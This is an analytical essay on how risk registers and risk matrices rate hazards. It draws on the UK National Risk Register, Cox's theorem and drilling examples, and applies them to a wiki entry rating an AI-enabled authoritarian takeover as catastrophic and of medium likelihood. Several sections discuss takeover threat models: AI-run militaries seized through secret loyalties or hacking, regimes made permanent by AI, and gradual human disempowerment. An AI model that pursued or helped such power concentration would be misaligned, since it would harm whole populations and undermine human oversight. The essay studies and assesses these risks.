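A pandemic is therefore both "high" likelihood and "highly unlikely". The 2026 guide calls 5–25% "High", and so does BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article for people who plan how businesses will keep running in a crisis. Infosecurity Magazine calls the same band "highly unlikely" when it reports on cyber attacks. The descriptions differ because the register's labels compare a risk with other emergencies, most of which are rarer, while the yardstick describes the chance that the event will happen at all.

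The two scales also divide the range in different places. "Remote chance" covers three register levels, so it applies both to a 4% risk and to one a hundred times less likely. At the high end, level 5 covers five of the yardstick's seven phrases. An analyst therefore can't always convert a phrase to a level or a level to a phrase.

Other scales put their middle somewhere else again:

| Scale | Name of the middle level | Chance |
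|---|---|---|
| UK National Risk Register | Level 3 | 1–5% |
| Longterm Wiki's sample entry | Medium | 15–35% |
| UK intelligence yardstick | Realistic probability | 40–50% |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | About as likely as not | 33–66% |

The figures in the last column range from 1% to 66% because the scales are used for different purposes. Intelligence analysts and climate scientists need words for everything from the nearly impossible to the nearly certain, so the middle of their scales is close to 50%. The register covers only unlikely emergencies, and its scale has to separate a 0.1% risk from a 3% one, so its middle is far lower.

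Readers can misinterpret a rating if they apply a different scale from the one used to make it. A British emergency planner who saw "catastrophic, medium" in the takeover entry could reasonably take it to mean a 1–5% chance within five years, or within two if the planner considered a takeover malicious. Both readings are far below the wiki's own 15–35%.

Even a numerical rating can change level when someone adapts it to a national register. The takeover article gives a 15–30% chance that a major democracy will fall within ten years. If we assume, for illustration, that there are ten major democracies with equal and independent risks, the UK's own chance over five years would be about 0.8% to 1.8%, which spans levels 2 and 3. A Staffordshire planner would call that "low" or "medium", while an intelligence analyst would call it a remote chance.

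### How well the register has done

COVID-19 was the register's hardest test. British governments had long listed a pandemic among the most serious risks to the country, so they had the right category, but in every edition before 2023 the scenario was an influenza-like illness. The human-disease entry in the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2*, from 2015, opens with influenza pandemics. Planners assumed that any new respiratory disease would have a lot in common with influenza, so a plan for one would cover much of what the other required.

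In July 2024, the Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, on resilience and preparedness ("Module 1"), that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It recommended that governments stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios, assess a wider range of scenarios, and consider how long-term and short-term risks interact.

The pandemic provides very little evidence about whether the likelihood was right. An event with a 5% chance happens one time in twenty, so a single pandemic is compatible with any figure in the 5–25% band and with many outside it. Testing the likelihoods would require counting how many of the scenarios in a band came true over several editions. COVID-19 did expose a weakness in the step before the scoring. Two diseases can belong in the same cell but need different plans, and a planner who has prepared for one may believe the whole risk is covered.

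A structural AI risk would be even more vulnerable to this mistake, because the forms it could take differ more than two respiratory diseases do. If the only takeover scenario were a military coup, officials could tighten control of military AI and complete every planned action while police forces bought the surveillance systems that make a slower takeover possible.

In its reply to the Inquiry, the government changed parts of the method. The pandemic scenario is now about "disease X", an unknown pathogen, and according to the 2026 guide, the share of people who fall ill could be higher or lower than the assumed 50%. In an update, the UK government (2025) also promised to review how to give alternative scenarios more prominence, and described new expert groups set up to challenge the assumptions behind each assessment. But the 2026 register keeps the core of the method, scoring each risk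 on a reasonable worst-case scenario. Eight entries are linked scenarios that show a second version of a risk, such as a regional power failure alongside a national one, but most risks have only one scenario.

The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws lessons from the academy's review of the government's method, recommends using scenarios to explore uncertainty. The academy is now working with the government on a pilot that starts by assessing how well the country could respond to a broader range of scenarios, and considers that alongside their impact. This approach might suit AI better than the present method, since officials can judge whether courts and election authorities could withstand an attempted takeover without first agreeing on how likely one is.

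In 2025 the government changed three scores in the register, each by one level. It lowered the likelihood of conventional attacks on infrastructure from 4 to 3, raised the likelihood of disruption to global oil trade routes from 2 to 3, and raised the impact of an African swine fever outbreak from 2 to 3. One level of likelihood is roughly a fivefold change, but these are still modest revisions, of the kind one would hope to see from a method that is working and getting new information.

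The 2026 revision of the water risk was much larger. In January 2025, "water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water" was in the bottom row of the matrix, with a "minor" impact. Eighteen months later it was in the top row, and its likelihood had risen from 5% or less to 5–25%. On the economic scale, moving from level 1 to level 5 would mean going from millions of pounds to tens of billions, but the UK government says it raised the impact score because further analysis found much more serious effects on essential services than it had expected.

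The government deserves credit for making the change openly. But the earlier score had been through the full procedure, with a responsible department, a defined scenario, published thresholds and outside experts, and it concerned pipes and treatment works that engineers have run for well over a century. If that rating could be four levels off, a language model's rating of the severity or likelihood of an AI takeover, made without any such procedure, could easily be off by as much.

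## Why a structural risk can be catastrophic yet medium in likelihood

A rater judges severity by supposing that the scenario has happened, and likelihood by asking whether it will. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill discusses events that could fix the course of the future for a very long time. He isn't confident that such events will occur, but he thinks they are likely enough that preparing for them is valuable. The mechanisms he names in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* include a global concentration of power and the use of advanced AI to enforce institutions.

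So a risk can consistently be rated "catastrophic" in severity and "medium" in likelihood. That doesn't show that both ratings are right for the takeover entry, which needs a separate argument for each.

### The case for "catastrophic"

Even short-lived regimes can do enormous harm. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and murdered about a quarter of the population. *Stable totalitarianism: an overview*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that totalitarian atrocities killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, and perhaps more than 100 million. A totalitarian regime that controlled much of the world could reach Chin's threshold of several million deaths within a few years.

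The larger claim is that AI could make such regimes last longer. According to 80,000 Hours, foreign rivals, resistance at home and failed successions have brought them down in the past, and AI could weaken all three threats. A state with a long lead in AI-designed weapons might defeat or intimidate every rival. Strikes and uprisings threaten a ruler who needs workers and soldiers, but Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration* that they have no force once machines do the work and the fighting. A dictator could also leave the army and the police under an AI system built to go on pursuing his goals after his death.

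People could also lose power without a dictator taking it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Labour has received about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a selfish reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. That reason would mostly disappear if its taxes came mainly from AI companies. Even brutal systems of the past needed people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. The paper warns that AI could remove this limit.

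They also explain why the loss might be hard to reverse. Voters could try to use the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from automation could spend some of that money on lobbying and swaying public opinion, win looser rules, and automate more. Bales adds that AI harms could weaken society's ability to respond. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong, repeated emergencies exhaust governments, and rich people who can pay for private hospitals and gated communities have less reason to act.

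These arguments lead to different kinds of catastrophe. In the milder version of disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich or get richer but lose their say over what the economy is for. Hadshar allows that rulers who felt completely secure might share their wealth and would have less reason to torture dissidents, though she doesn't find this very reassuring. Such a world would score low on a scale based on deaths and money, but it could still get the highest score on Bales's definition, the loss of humanity's long-term potential.

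### Whether such a regime would last

The best reason to doubt the claim of permanence is that most totalitarian regimes have survived for only a few decades. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, and the Kim dynasty had ruled North Korea for 76 years when 80,000 Hours wrote about it.

If such regimes last thirty years on average, they have about a 3.3% chance of falling in any given year. For a regime to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, AI would have to cut that to below 0.07%, a reduction of nearly fifty times, and keep it there the whole time despite social and technical change.

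The strongest severity claim, that the regime would be permanent, holds only if AI eliminates all three threats to it. Suppose that rivals, resistance and succession each account for a third of the 3.3%. A regime that eliminated two of them would still have a 1.1% chance of falling each year. Half of such regimes would be gone within about sixty years, which would be terrible for two generations but not permanent.

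The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so permanent control isn't really at issue. He may be right, but it makes no difference to a risk register, because a dictatorship of ten thousand years would get the top severity rating on any sensible scale.

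### Where the author draws the scenario

A hazard such as AI-assisted repression can cause mild or severe harm. Let P(S ≥ s) be the chance that the harm, S, reaches at least severity s within a given period. As s rises, this chance can only fall or stay the same, because any outcome that reaches a high severity also reaches every lower one. The hazard is therefore described by a curve, and whoever writes a register entry chooses one point on it.

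Here is a set of beliefs that one forecaster might hold about the years to 2050. The percentages are invented, and the likelihood labels treat 15–35% as medium, like the Longterm Wiki's sample entry:

| Harm at least as bad as | Chance | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some AI-assisted erosion of a major democracy | 90% | Moderate | High |
| The fall of a major democracy | 25% | Serious | Medium |
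| Dictatorship over much of the world | 4% | Catastrophic | Low |
| Permanent dictatorship over much of the world | 0.5% | Catastrophic | Low |

The forecaster's beliefs are the same in every row, but the ratings differ, and no row combines catastrophic severity with medium likelihood. Someone who gave a worldwide dictatorship, say, a 20% chance could consistently assign both ratings, but someone could also arrive at them by mistakenly combining the bottom row's severity with the second row's likelihood. The wiki's percentages for the fall of a major democracy make that mistake easy.

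The choice of scenario also explains much of the gap between published numbers. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism, meaning a regime that lasts for centuries or millennia, at below 1% over roughly the next century. The wiki's article gives 30–50% over thirty years for the fall of a major democracy. The two estimates are compatible. Hadshar stresses how far apart such outcomes are, arguing that even a group that seized the world's most powerful government would not control all the important decisions about the future, because no single institution does so today.

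### Several steps, several routes

The worst outcomes need several things to go wrong in turn. A route through a military coup might have four steps:

1. An army hands much of its fighting power to AI systems.
2. A small group gains control of them.
3. Its coup succeeds.
4. The group extends its power far beyond one country and keeps it.

Hadshar describes three ways the second step could happen. Developers could train the systems to obey one official instead of the law, someone could build a secret loyalty into them, or an attacker could hack them.

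If each step has a 70% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 0.7⁴ = 24%, which is "medium" on the wiki's sample scale even though every step is more likely than not. The result would be 13% at 60% per step and 41% at 80%, so two people who disagree only slightly about each step can reach very different estimates.

80,000 Hours also reaches its figure of below 1% by multiplying probabilities. It gives a would-be permanent ruler a 5% chance of succeeding, if success is possible and somebody tries, so the other probabilities must multiply to less than 20%. A reader who accepted those but put the ruler's chance at 50% would get a total ten times as high, up to 10%. The charity says it is very unsure of all its numbers.

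A single chain leaves out the other ways of reaching the same end. The wiki's diagram has three routes, which differ in their early steps but share the last two, global spread and permanence. Suppose, for illustration, that each route has four steps at 70%:

- One route alone: 0.7⁴ = 24%
- Three entirely separate routes: 1 − (1 − 0.24)³ = 56%
- Three routes that share their last two steps: (1 − 0.51³) × 0.7² = 42.5%

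In the third case, each route has a 49% chance of getting through its own two steps, and there is an 87% chance that at least one does. The shared steps must also happen, and their combined chance is 49%, so the total can't exceed 49% however many routes there are. For the takeover entry, this means the number of ways a country could lose its freedom matters less than whether repression could spread worldwide and become permanent.

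The last two sums assume that the routes' steps succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful. Hadshar identifies three dynamics that could concentrate power: seizing institutions, amassing wealth, and interfering with people's ability to understand what is happening. Each makes the others easier. Bales similarly argues that AI systems could more easily take over a society already weakened by other AI harms. When early steps make later ones more likely, a rater who estimates each step on its own and multiplies the results will underestimate the overall likelihood.

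Interactions can also reduce danger. Bales notes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. He reasonably leaves such effects aside because he is studying how things could go badly wrong, but a rater estimating overall likelihood needs to include them.

### How long the rater looks ahead

A constant 1% chance per year comes to 4.9% over five years (1 − 0.99⁵) and about 22% over twenty-five. The five-year figure falls in the UK's middle band of 1–5%, and the twenty-five-year figure is "medium" on the wiki's sample scale. In this case the wiki's longer period happens to offset its higher band, so a British official and a wiki editor could both call the likelihood "medium", give very different percentages and still agree about the hazard.

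But the danger from AI is unlikely to stay constant as AI systems take over more work and gain new abilities. If the yearly chance instead rises steadily, from about 0.08% in the first year to about 1.9% in the twenty-fifth, the chance over twenty-five years is still 22%, but over the first five it is only 1.1%. An official who looks five years ahead would put this risk near the bottom of the UK's middle band, and might do so again at the next review or two, leaving less time for prevention.

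At the other extreme, 80,000 Hours quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. Spread evenly, that is about a 0.13% chance that such a government emerges in any 25-year period. If nearly all the danger comes in the next few decades, the chance for those decades could be close to 5%. Using Caplan's number to rate the takeover entry's likelihood therefore requires a view on when the danger would come.

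### "Medium" as an admission of ignorance

Some raters write "medium" because they don't know whether the risk is high or low. For example, a rater might think the chance of a takeover is 50% if AI makes authoritarian rule much more durable and 2% if it doesn't, but be unable to tell which is true. Weighting the two equally gives (0.5 × 50%) + (0.5 × 2%) = 26%. That figure is an average of two very different possibilities, and the rater doesn't think the risk is 26% in either one.

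Two raters can both put a risk at 26% and call it "medium", one because they have good evidence for that figure and the other because they think the true chance is equally likely to be 2% or 50%. Say a safeguard costs £20 million and fully prevents a loss of £100 million. The expected loss is £26 million, so if both raters have to decide today, both should buy the safeguard. But if a study could first reveal the true chance, only the uncertain rater would have a reason to pay for the study, because the well-informed one would learn nothing. The uncertain rater would skip the safeguard if the answer was 2%, accepting an expected loss of £2 million, and buy it if the answer was 50%. The study would cut their average cost from £20 million to £11 million, so it is worth up to £9 million to them.

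Doing more research first makes sense only if safeguards can wait. Safeguards against concentrated power may not be able to, since people in authority might remove protections that become inconvenient, as Hadshar warns. A rater who is unsure may therefore have to fund some safeguards before knowing whether they are needed. Either way, people choosing between research and safeguards need to know how strong the evidence is for a "medium" rating.

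### What never gets onto the list

Compilers also affect the pattern of ratings by deciding which catastrophes to include. Bales compares his method to that of NASA engineers, who look for mission failures plausible enough to be worth exploring, without trying to show that they will happen. Chin chose six catastrophic risks because people commonly discuss them, and assigned no probabilities. Both are sensible ways to choose a subject for research, but a register built like this will contain mostly catastrophes of medium likelihood. It will include few remote risks, and few near-certain catastrophes because people treat those as emergencies rather than risks.

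Selection can also push the likelihood estimates up. If compilers include every risk that seems to have at least a 10% chance of occurring, they will include some that they have overestimated and leave out some that they have underestimated. The estimates for the listed risks will therefore be too high on average.

Risks missing from a list still matter. If a list left out 200 independent catastrophes with a 0.1% chance each, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%, enough for the group to count as one more "medium" entry.

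The way risks are selected for the register explains why so many entries near the takeover entry are also rated "medium" in likelihood, but it can't show whether that rating is right for a takeover.

### Whether people fight back

Raters also have to decide how much resistance to expect. 80,000 Hours says its estimate is low partly because it expects the rest of the world to oppose anyone who tries to make their rule permanent. Most other countries would have strong reasons to resist, and the charity suggests that some of NATO's military spending, which totaled almost $1.2 trillion in 2023, might count as effort against this risk. Hadshar likewise notes that most of today's powerful people stand to lose if a small group takes control.

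Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful. They expect competition to push out companies and governments that refuse to delegate to AI, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. Societies also push back, through conflict, organised opposition and changes of attitude, so he concludes that these scenarios are unlikely to unfold as written. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

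Jedlička is right that a forecast needs both kinds of feedback, though he somewhat understates his opponents' case. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they give reasons why this might fail. His argument also lowers the estimated likelihood of one particular path more than that of a bad outcome overall. He expects social conflict over AI to create more possible futures, and in some of them a government could use the unrest to justify emergency powers.

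The assumption about resistance can change the rating by itself. Take an invented case in which a takeover has a 60% chance if nobody organises against it and a 10% chance if people do, and in which they have a 75% chance of organising:

(0.25 × 60%) + (0.75 × 10%) = 22.5%

On the wiki's sample scale, the likelihood is above medium if the rater assumes no resistance, below medium if the rater assumes resistance, and medium if the rater allows for both possibilities. Any of these could be a fair estimate, but only if the rater states the assumption in the entry.

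Publishing the estimate can also change the likelihood. Jedlička cites the example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will and rush to withdraw their money. A reassuring rating could do similar damage. If readers took 22.5% to mean that resistance was certain, and the chance that people organise fell from 75% to 50% as a result, the likelihood would rise to 35%. 80,000 Hours concludes that people might work on the problem partly to make sure the resistance it expects happens.

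### Harm that has no date

All these calculations treat a takeover as something that either happens or doesn't. Critics can fairly reply that gradual harm doesn't occur at any one moment, so there is no event to assign a probability to. In her introduction to an interview with Hadshar, Qureshi reports Hadshar's view that power could become extremely concentrated without a coup or any dramatic end to democracy, because elections might continue but stop mattering.

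Some slow processes do end in a sudden event. Chin compares gradual loss of control to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, briefly wiping out almost $1 trillion. Trading firms had spent years handing their decisions to fast algorithms before the crash. A forecaster could have estimated the probability of a crash that size, even though nobody could say exactly when markets became fragile.

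When no such event is likely, a probability can instead describe the state of the world on a chosen date. Labour's share of US GDP is a possible measure, since Kulveit and colleagues treat it as one source of ordinary people's influence. A forecaster might give a 30% chance that it will be below 50% in 2050, a 10% chance that it will be below 40%, and a 2% chance that it will be below 20%. These forecasts form a curve like the one for takeover scenarios, so the register's author still has to choose which threshold counts as the harm.

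In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, roughly how widely possible futures differ in how good they are, will fall by about a third this century. This estimate describes a gradual loss of options without relying on a threshold or any event, but it would be very hard to test.

The objection still applies to the claim of irreversibility, on which much of the "catastrophic" rating depends. Forecasters will be able to look up labour's share of income in 2050, but not whether people could still take back control, because that depends on what would happen if they tried, and they may never try. Two forecasters could agree on every published statistic and still disagree about whether the point of no return had passed. Any estimate of the likelihood of permanent authoritarian rule therefore includes a judgment that nobody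 can check by the end of the register's time frame.

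## What the mathematics of risk matrices shows

A risk matrix is meant to rank risks by priority, so one test is whether risks with larger expected losses get higher priorities. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that matrices often fail this test and that in some conditions they do worse than tossing a coin.

Cox's analysis treats likelihood and severity as numbers between 0 and 1, and the size of a risk as their product. A risk with a likelihood of 0.5 and a severity of 0.6 has a size of 0.3. Each cell of the matrix covers a range of both numbers, and a reader who sees only the cell's colour has to infer the risk's size from it.

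### Three conditions and one possible colouring

Cox sets three conditions for a sensible matrix. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post for project managers, explains the conditions and most of the proofs.

The first requirement, weak consistency, is that every risk in the top category (red) must be larger than every risk in the bottom category (green). Suppose a green cell and a red cell meet at a severity of 0.5, and both cover likelihoods from 0.3 to 0.7. A risk in the green cell with severity 0.49 and likelihood 0.69 has a size (severity times likelihood) of 0.34, but a risk in the red cell with severity 0.51 and likelihood 0.31 has a size of only 0.16. So a red cell can never share an edge with a green one. There also can't be a red cell in the bottom row or the left column, because those cells include risks whose likelihood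 or severity, and therefore size, is almost zero. A consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

Betweenness means that a risk rising in both likelihood and severity has to pass through an intermediate cell between green and red, so a small rise can't take it straight from one to the other. No two-by-two matrix can meet this condition.

Under consistent colouring, risks of equal size should get equal ratings, but rectangular cells make this impossible to achieve fully. A line through all risks of one size slopes downwards, because a lower likelihood needs a higher severity to make up for it. The borders between cells are horizontal or vertical, so the line must pass through cells of different colours. Cox therefore applies the condition only to red and green, and allows inconsistencies involving the intermediate colour.

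For a three-by-three matrix with three colours, only one colouring meets all three conditions:

| Likelihood | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low | Green | Green | Green |

A four-by-four matrix also has only one valid coloring, with the left column and bottom row green, the four cells at the top right red, and the remaining five yellow. A five-by-five matrix has two, according to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021).

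An unlikely catastrophe is green in this matrix, which many people would find alarming. It is green because the bottom row extends down to zero probability. The "catastrophic but unlikely" cell covers both a 20% chance of disaster and a one-in-a-billion chance, and if it were yellow, the one-in-a-billion risk would get a higher priority than many larger risks. Taggart and Wilke (2025), of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, arrived at the same green row and column for a practical reason in *Warnings based on risk matrices*. They point out that severe weather is always at least "unlikely", so a yellow cell in the bottom row would, if taken literally, put the public under a permanent warning.

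Cox's result depends on expected loss being the right measure of a risk. People who would pay more than the expected loss to avoid very large disasters might colour the bottom right cell yellow on purpose. That is defensible, but the colours then no longer rank risks by expected loss.

"AI-Enabled Authoritarian Takeover", rated catastrophic in severity and medium in likelihood, would be yellow. If each scale is divided into equal thirds, green risks range in size from 0 to 0.33, yellow ones from 0.11 to 0.67, and red ones from 0.44 to 1. A yellow risk can therefore be smaller than a green one or larger than a red one. In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014) stress that Cox's yellow is meant to separate red from green, not to identify medium-sized risks. They reviewed 30 oil and gas industry papers that recommended matrices, and all 30 used yellow to mean medium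 risk.

A comparison of two risks is certain to be right only when one is red and the other green, so the matrix has poor resolution. If likelihood and severity are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, the chance that two random risks fall one in red and one in green is 2 × 1/9 × 5/9, or about 12%, in the three-by-three matrix and about 22% in the four-by-four. Cox estimates that typical matrices can compare fewer than 10% of random pairs correctly and unambiguously.

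### How a matrix can rank risks backwards

Poor resolution leaves a reader guessing, but a matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Cox's worst case, which Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, restate and test, is a set of risks whose likelihood falls by exactly as much as their severity rises. Take a two-by-two matrix split at 0.5 on both scales. A risk that is high on both is rated high, a risk that is low on both is rated low, and anything else is medium. Now suppose that for every risk, likelihood plus severity comes to 0.75. Here are five of them:

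| Likelihood | Severity | Size | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 | Medium |

Both of the "low" risks are larger than all three "medium" ones, and every other low risk on this line is also larger than every medium one. A risk with severity s has size s × (0.75 − s). It is rated low only if its severity and likelihood are both below 0.5, so its severity must lie between 0.25 and 0.5. Within that range, the size is above 0.125 and peaks at 0.141 in the middle. Outside it, the size is at most 0.125 and falls to zero at either end of the line.

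A team that used this matrix to pick the larger of two risks would do better by flipping a coin. If the risks are spread evenly along the line, then in four pairs out of nine, one risk is rated low and the other medium, and the team picks the wrong one every time. In the other five, both risks have the same rating, so the team guesses and is right half the time. Overall, it is right in 28% of cases.

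A risk matrix raises a risk's rating for a high value on either severity or likelihood, however low the other value is. But for a given sum, the product of the two values is largest when they are balanced. When severity and likelihood are negatively correlated, a risk that is high on one scale tends to be low on the other, and the matrix gives higher ratings to these unbalanced risks even though their products can be very small.

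But negative correlation alone doesn't cause these errors. If likelihood and severity add up to 1.25 instead of 0.75, the correlation is just as strong, but the matrix gets every comparison between different ratings right. The balanced risks now fall in the high cell, with sizes above 0.375, and the lopsided ones fall in the medium cells, with sizes below that. The team's success rate rises from 28% to 72%. If likelihood and severity are independent and evenly spread, it is about 76%. These results depend on how the risks are distributed, and there is no reason to expect real risks to follow an even spread or a straight line. Cox's average figures are therefore a warning about what can happen and shouldn't be read as the error rate of a particular register.

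Vatanpour and colleagues looked for reversals in real data. They took twelve infections that can spread through blood transfusions, with estimates of how common each was in Canada from 1987 to 1996, and placed them in a matrix adapted from guidance by Britain's National Health Service. Severity and frequency had a strong negative rank correlation of −0.81, but both infections rated medium were still larger risks than all ten rated low, so there were no reversals. The researchers produced one only by adding four invented infections based on a curve fitted to the data. The test was small and used severities that the researchers assigned by judgment, but it shows that a strong negative correlation does not always cause reversals in practice.

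The same concern may apply to AI risks. Nearly all of the gravest entries in the Longterm Wiki's table are rated "medium", the lowest likelihood it uses. This hints at a negative correlation between severity and likelihood, since no milder entry can be rated less likely than that. But it does not establish Cox's worst case, because a correlation between labels cannot show where the real risks lie on the grid.

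A more basic problem with the register is that a grid treating severity and likelihood alike gives likelihood too much influence. If "medium" starts at 15%, the likelihoods of risks rated medium or higher differ by less than a factor of seven, while their harms can differ by factors of thousands, so severity should nearly always decide their order. A 15% chance of a million deaths means 150,000 expected deaths, while a 90% chance of ten thousand deaths means 9,000. A grid that ranks "serious, high" level with "catastrophic, medium" would rate these risks equally, and one with an extra row for "very high" could easily rank the smaller risk higher.

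Reversals can also come from how a rater counts events. Krisper repeats an example from Cox that uses a US military standard. One fuel system leaks an ounce five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating, but each small leak is negligible in severity, so the first system is rated a medium risk and the second a high one. Over a week, the first system leaks 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second. Gradual political harm can be misrated in the same way. If officials erode press freedom through many small decisions about licences and data access, a rater who judges the severity of each decision separately will record only frequent, minor risks.

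### One cell, very different risks

Range compression means that risks of very different size get the same rating. The cell for catastrophic severity and medium likelihood is an extreme example. Assume that "medium" means 15–35%, as in the wiki's sample entry, and that "catastrophic" means anything from a million deaths upwards. Two risks could then share the cell:

- 15% × 1 million deaths = 150,000 expected deaths
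- 35% × 1 billion deaths = 350 million expected deaths

The second is about 2,300 times as large as the first. Likelihood accounts for a factor of only 2.3 (35% versus 15%), and severity accounts for the other factor of 1,000, because the top category has a minimum but no maximum. If the category ended at ten million deaths and a higher one began there, the largest risk in the cell would be 3.5 million expected deaths, or 23 times the smallest. Adding severity levels would separate catastrophic risks far better than dividing "medium" likelihood more finely.

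Open-ended categories are common in industry too. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary of the study by Thomas and colleagues for petroleum engineers, describes a matrix in which "catastrophic" starts at $20 million. A loss of $50 billion, on the scale of BP's loss in the 2010 Macondo blowout, gets the same rating as a loss just over $20 million. Vatanpour and colleagues found that even their "low" category contained infections whose risks differed by a factor of 1,000, a compression that occurred because one colour covered many cells.

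Compression matters less when every risk in a cell will get the same treatment anyway. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, argues that any risk in the top ten needs attention, and that it hardly matters whether it ranks third or fourth. That is true when the two risks are similar in size. But when the third is 2,300 times as large as the fourth, the difference matters, because a measure that is far too expensive for the fourth could be well worth its cost for the third. Talbot also argues that any assessment tool can give identical ratings to different risks, but a tool that records 150,000 and 350 million as numbers keeps them distinct.

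### Multiplying the levels

Many organisations number the levels and multiply them, so that a severity of 3 and a likelihood of 2 give a score of 6. The score is not an expected loss, although it is calculated like one, because numbers on an ordinal scale only rank the levels. Krisper compares them to placings in a sports event, which don't show how far behind the runner-up was. Replacing "high" and "moderate" with 3 and 2 adds no information about the risk, so it doesn't make the levels meaningful to multiply.

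Any numbers that keep the levels in the same order are equally legitimate labels, and the ranking can depend on which ones an organisation happens to pick. Compare a risk of catastrophic severity and medium likelihood with one of serious severity and high likelihood:

| Numbers for the three severity levels | Numbers for the three likelihood levels | Catastrophic, medium | Serious, high |
|---|---|---|---|
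| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 4 = 8 |

The ratings are the same in every row, but the two risks tie in the first, the catastrophic one ranks higher in the second, and the more likely one ranks higher in the third.

Some organisations add the levels instead of multiplying them. The two methods often rank risks differently, although Talbot, who adds the levels in his own example of a matrix, writes that multiplying would give the same functional results. On five-point scales, adding ranks a risk with severity 5 and likelihood 1 above a risk with severity 3 and likelihood 2 (6 against 5), while multiplying ranks it below (5 against 6). Adding favours rare catastrophes, so the choice of method can decide whether a takeover comes above or below a more ordinary risk.

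Thomas and colleagues show how much this matters with a published drilling example. Fluid escapes from a well during drilling, and there are three possible bad outcomes. Most of the papers they reviewed number the levels so that 6 is the worst, but five of the thirty number them the other way round, so that 1 is the worst and the lowest score has the highest priority. The assumed losses below are the ones that Thomas and colleagues use elsewhere in their analysis:

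| Outcome | Chance | Assumed loss | Expected loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) |
| Well-control problems | 10% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) |

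A blowout ranks first or last in priority depending only on the direction of the numbering. Its expected loss is twice that of either alternative, yet the more popular numbering ranks it last. The reverse numbering happens to rank the blowout correctly, but it places well-control problems behind fluid losses, even though well-control problems have a very slightly larger expected loss.

Where the category boundaries are set can also change the ranking. Thomas and colleagues made each category n times as wide as the one before and tried values of n from 2 to a little over 3. They varied the likelihood categories and then the severity categories, numbering them in both ascending and descending order. In three of these four set-ups, the ranking of the same three outcomes changed with n, though an engineer has no scientific reason to prefer an n of 2.2 to one of 2.6.

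Scores also understate how far apart risks are. In the drilling matrix, moving from the third severity level to the fourth raises the score by a third, from 3 to 4, but raises the loss at the category's midpoint by 380%, from $625,000 to $3 million.

Multiplication causes only some of these problems. A team that reads a colour directly off a grid doesn't multiply scores, so the direction of the numbering can't affect its ranking, but the category limits still can. Colours can also rank a risk above one with a larger expected loss. In another matrix that Thomas and colleagues analyse, a 45% chance of losing $25 million (an expected loss of $11.25 million) is red, while a 5% chance of losing $250 million (an expected loss of $12.5 million) is yellow. Eight of the thirty papers used a matrix with this kind of structure.

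### Why a correct ranking still can't set a budget

Even a matrix with no reversals would be a poor guide to spending, because it doesn't show what can be done about each risk or what that would cost. Suppose a high-priority risk has an expected loss of £10 million, and the best available measure costs £5 million and would reduce that loss by £1 million. A medium-priority risk has an expected loss of £4 million, and a measure costing £500,000 would reduce it by £2 million. An organisation that worked down its list from the top would wrongly start with the first measure, which costs ten times as much as the second and prevents half as much loss. Cox concludes that the categories in a matrix can't be the basis for allocating resources effectively.

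Talbot agrees, and says that matrices were never meant to do this. The risk manager has to choose the measures, and should also consider costs and benefits and how one measure might reduce several risks. His example is a leaking pipe in a staff kitchen. A matrix rates the risk that someone slips as low, but a plumber costs so little that the organisation should obviously fix the pipe. He thinks most of the known flaws arise only when people use a matrix on its own, and that this is rare.

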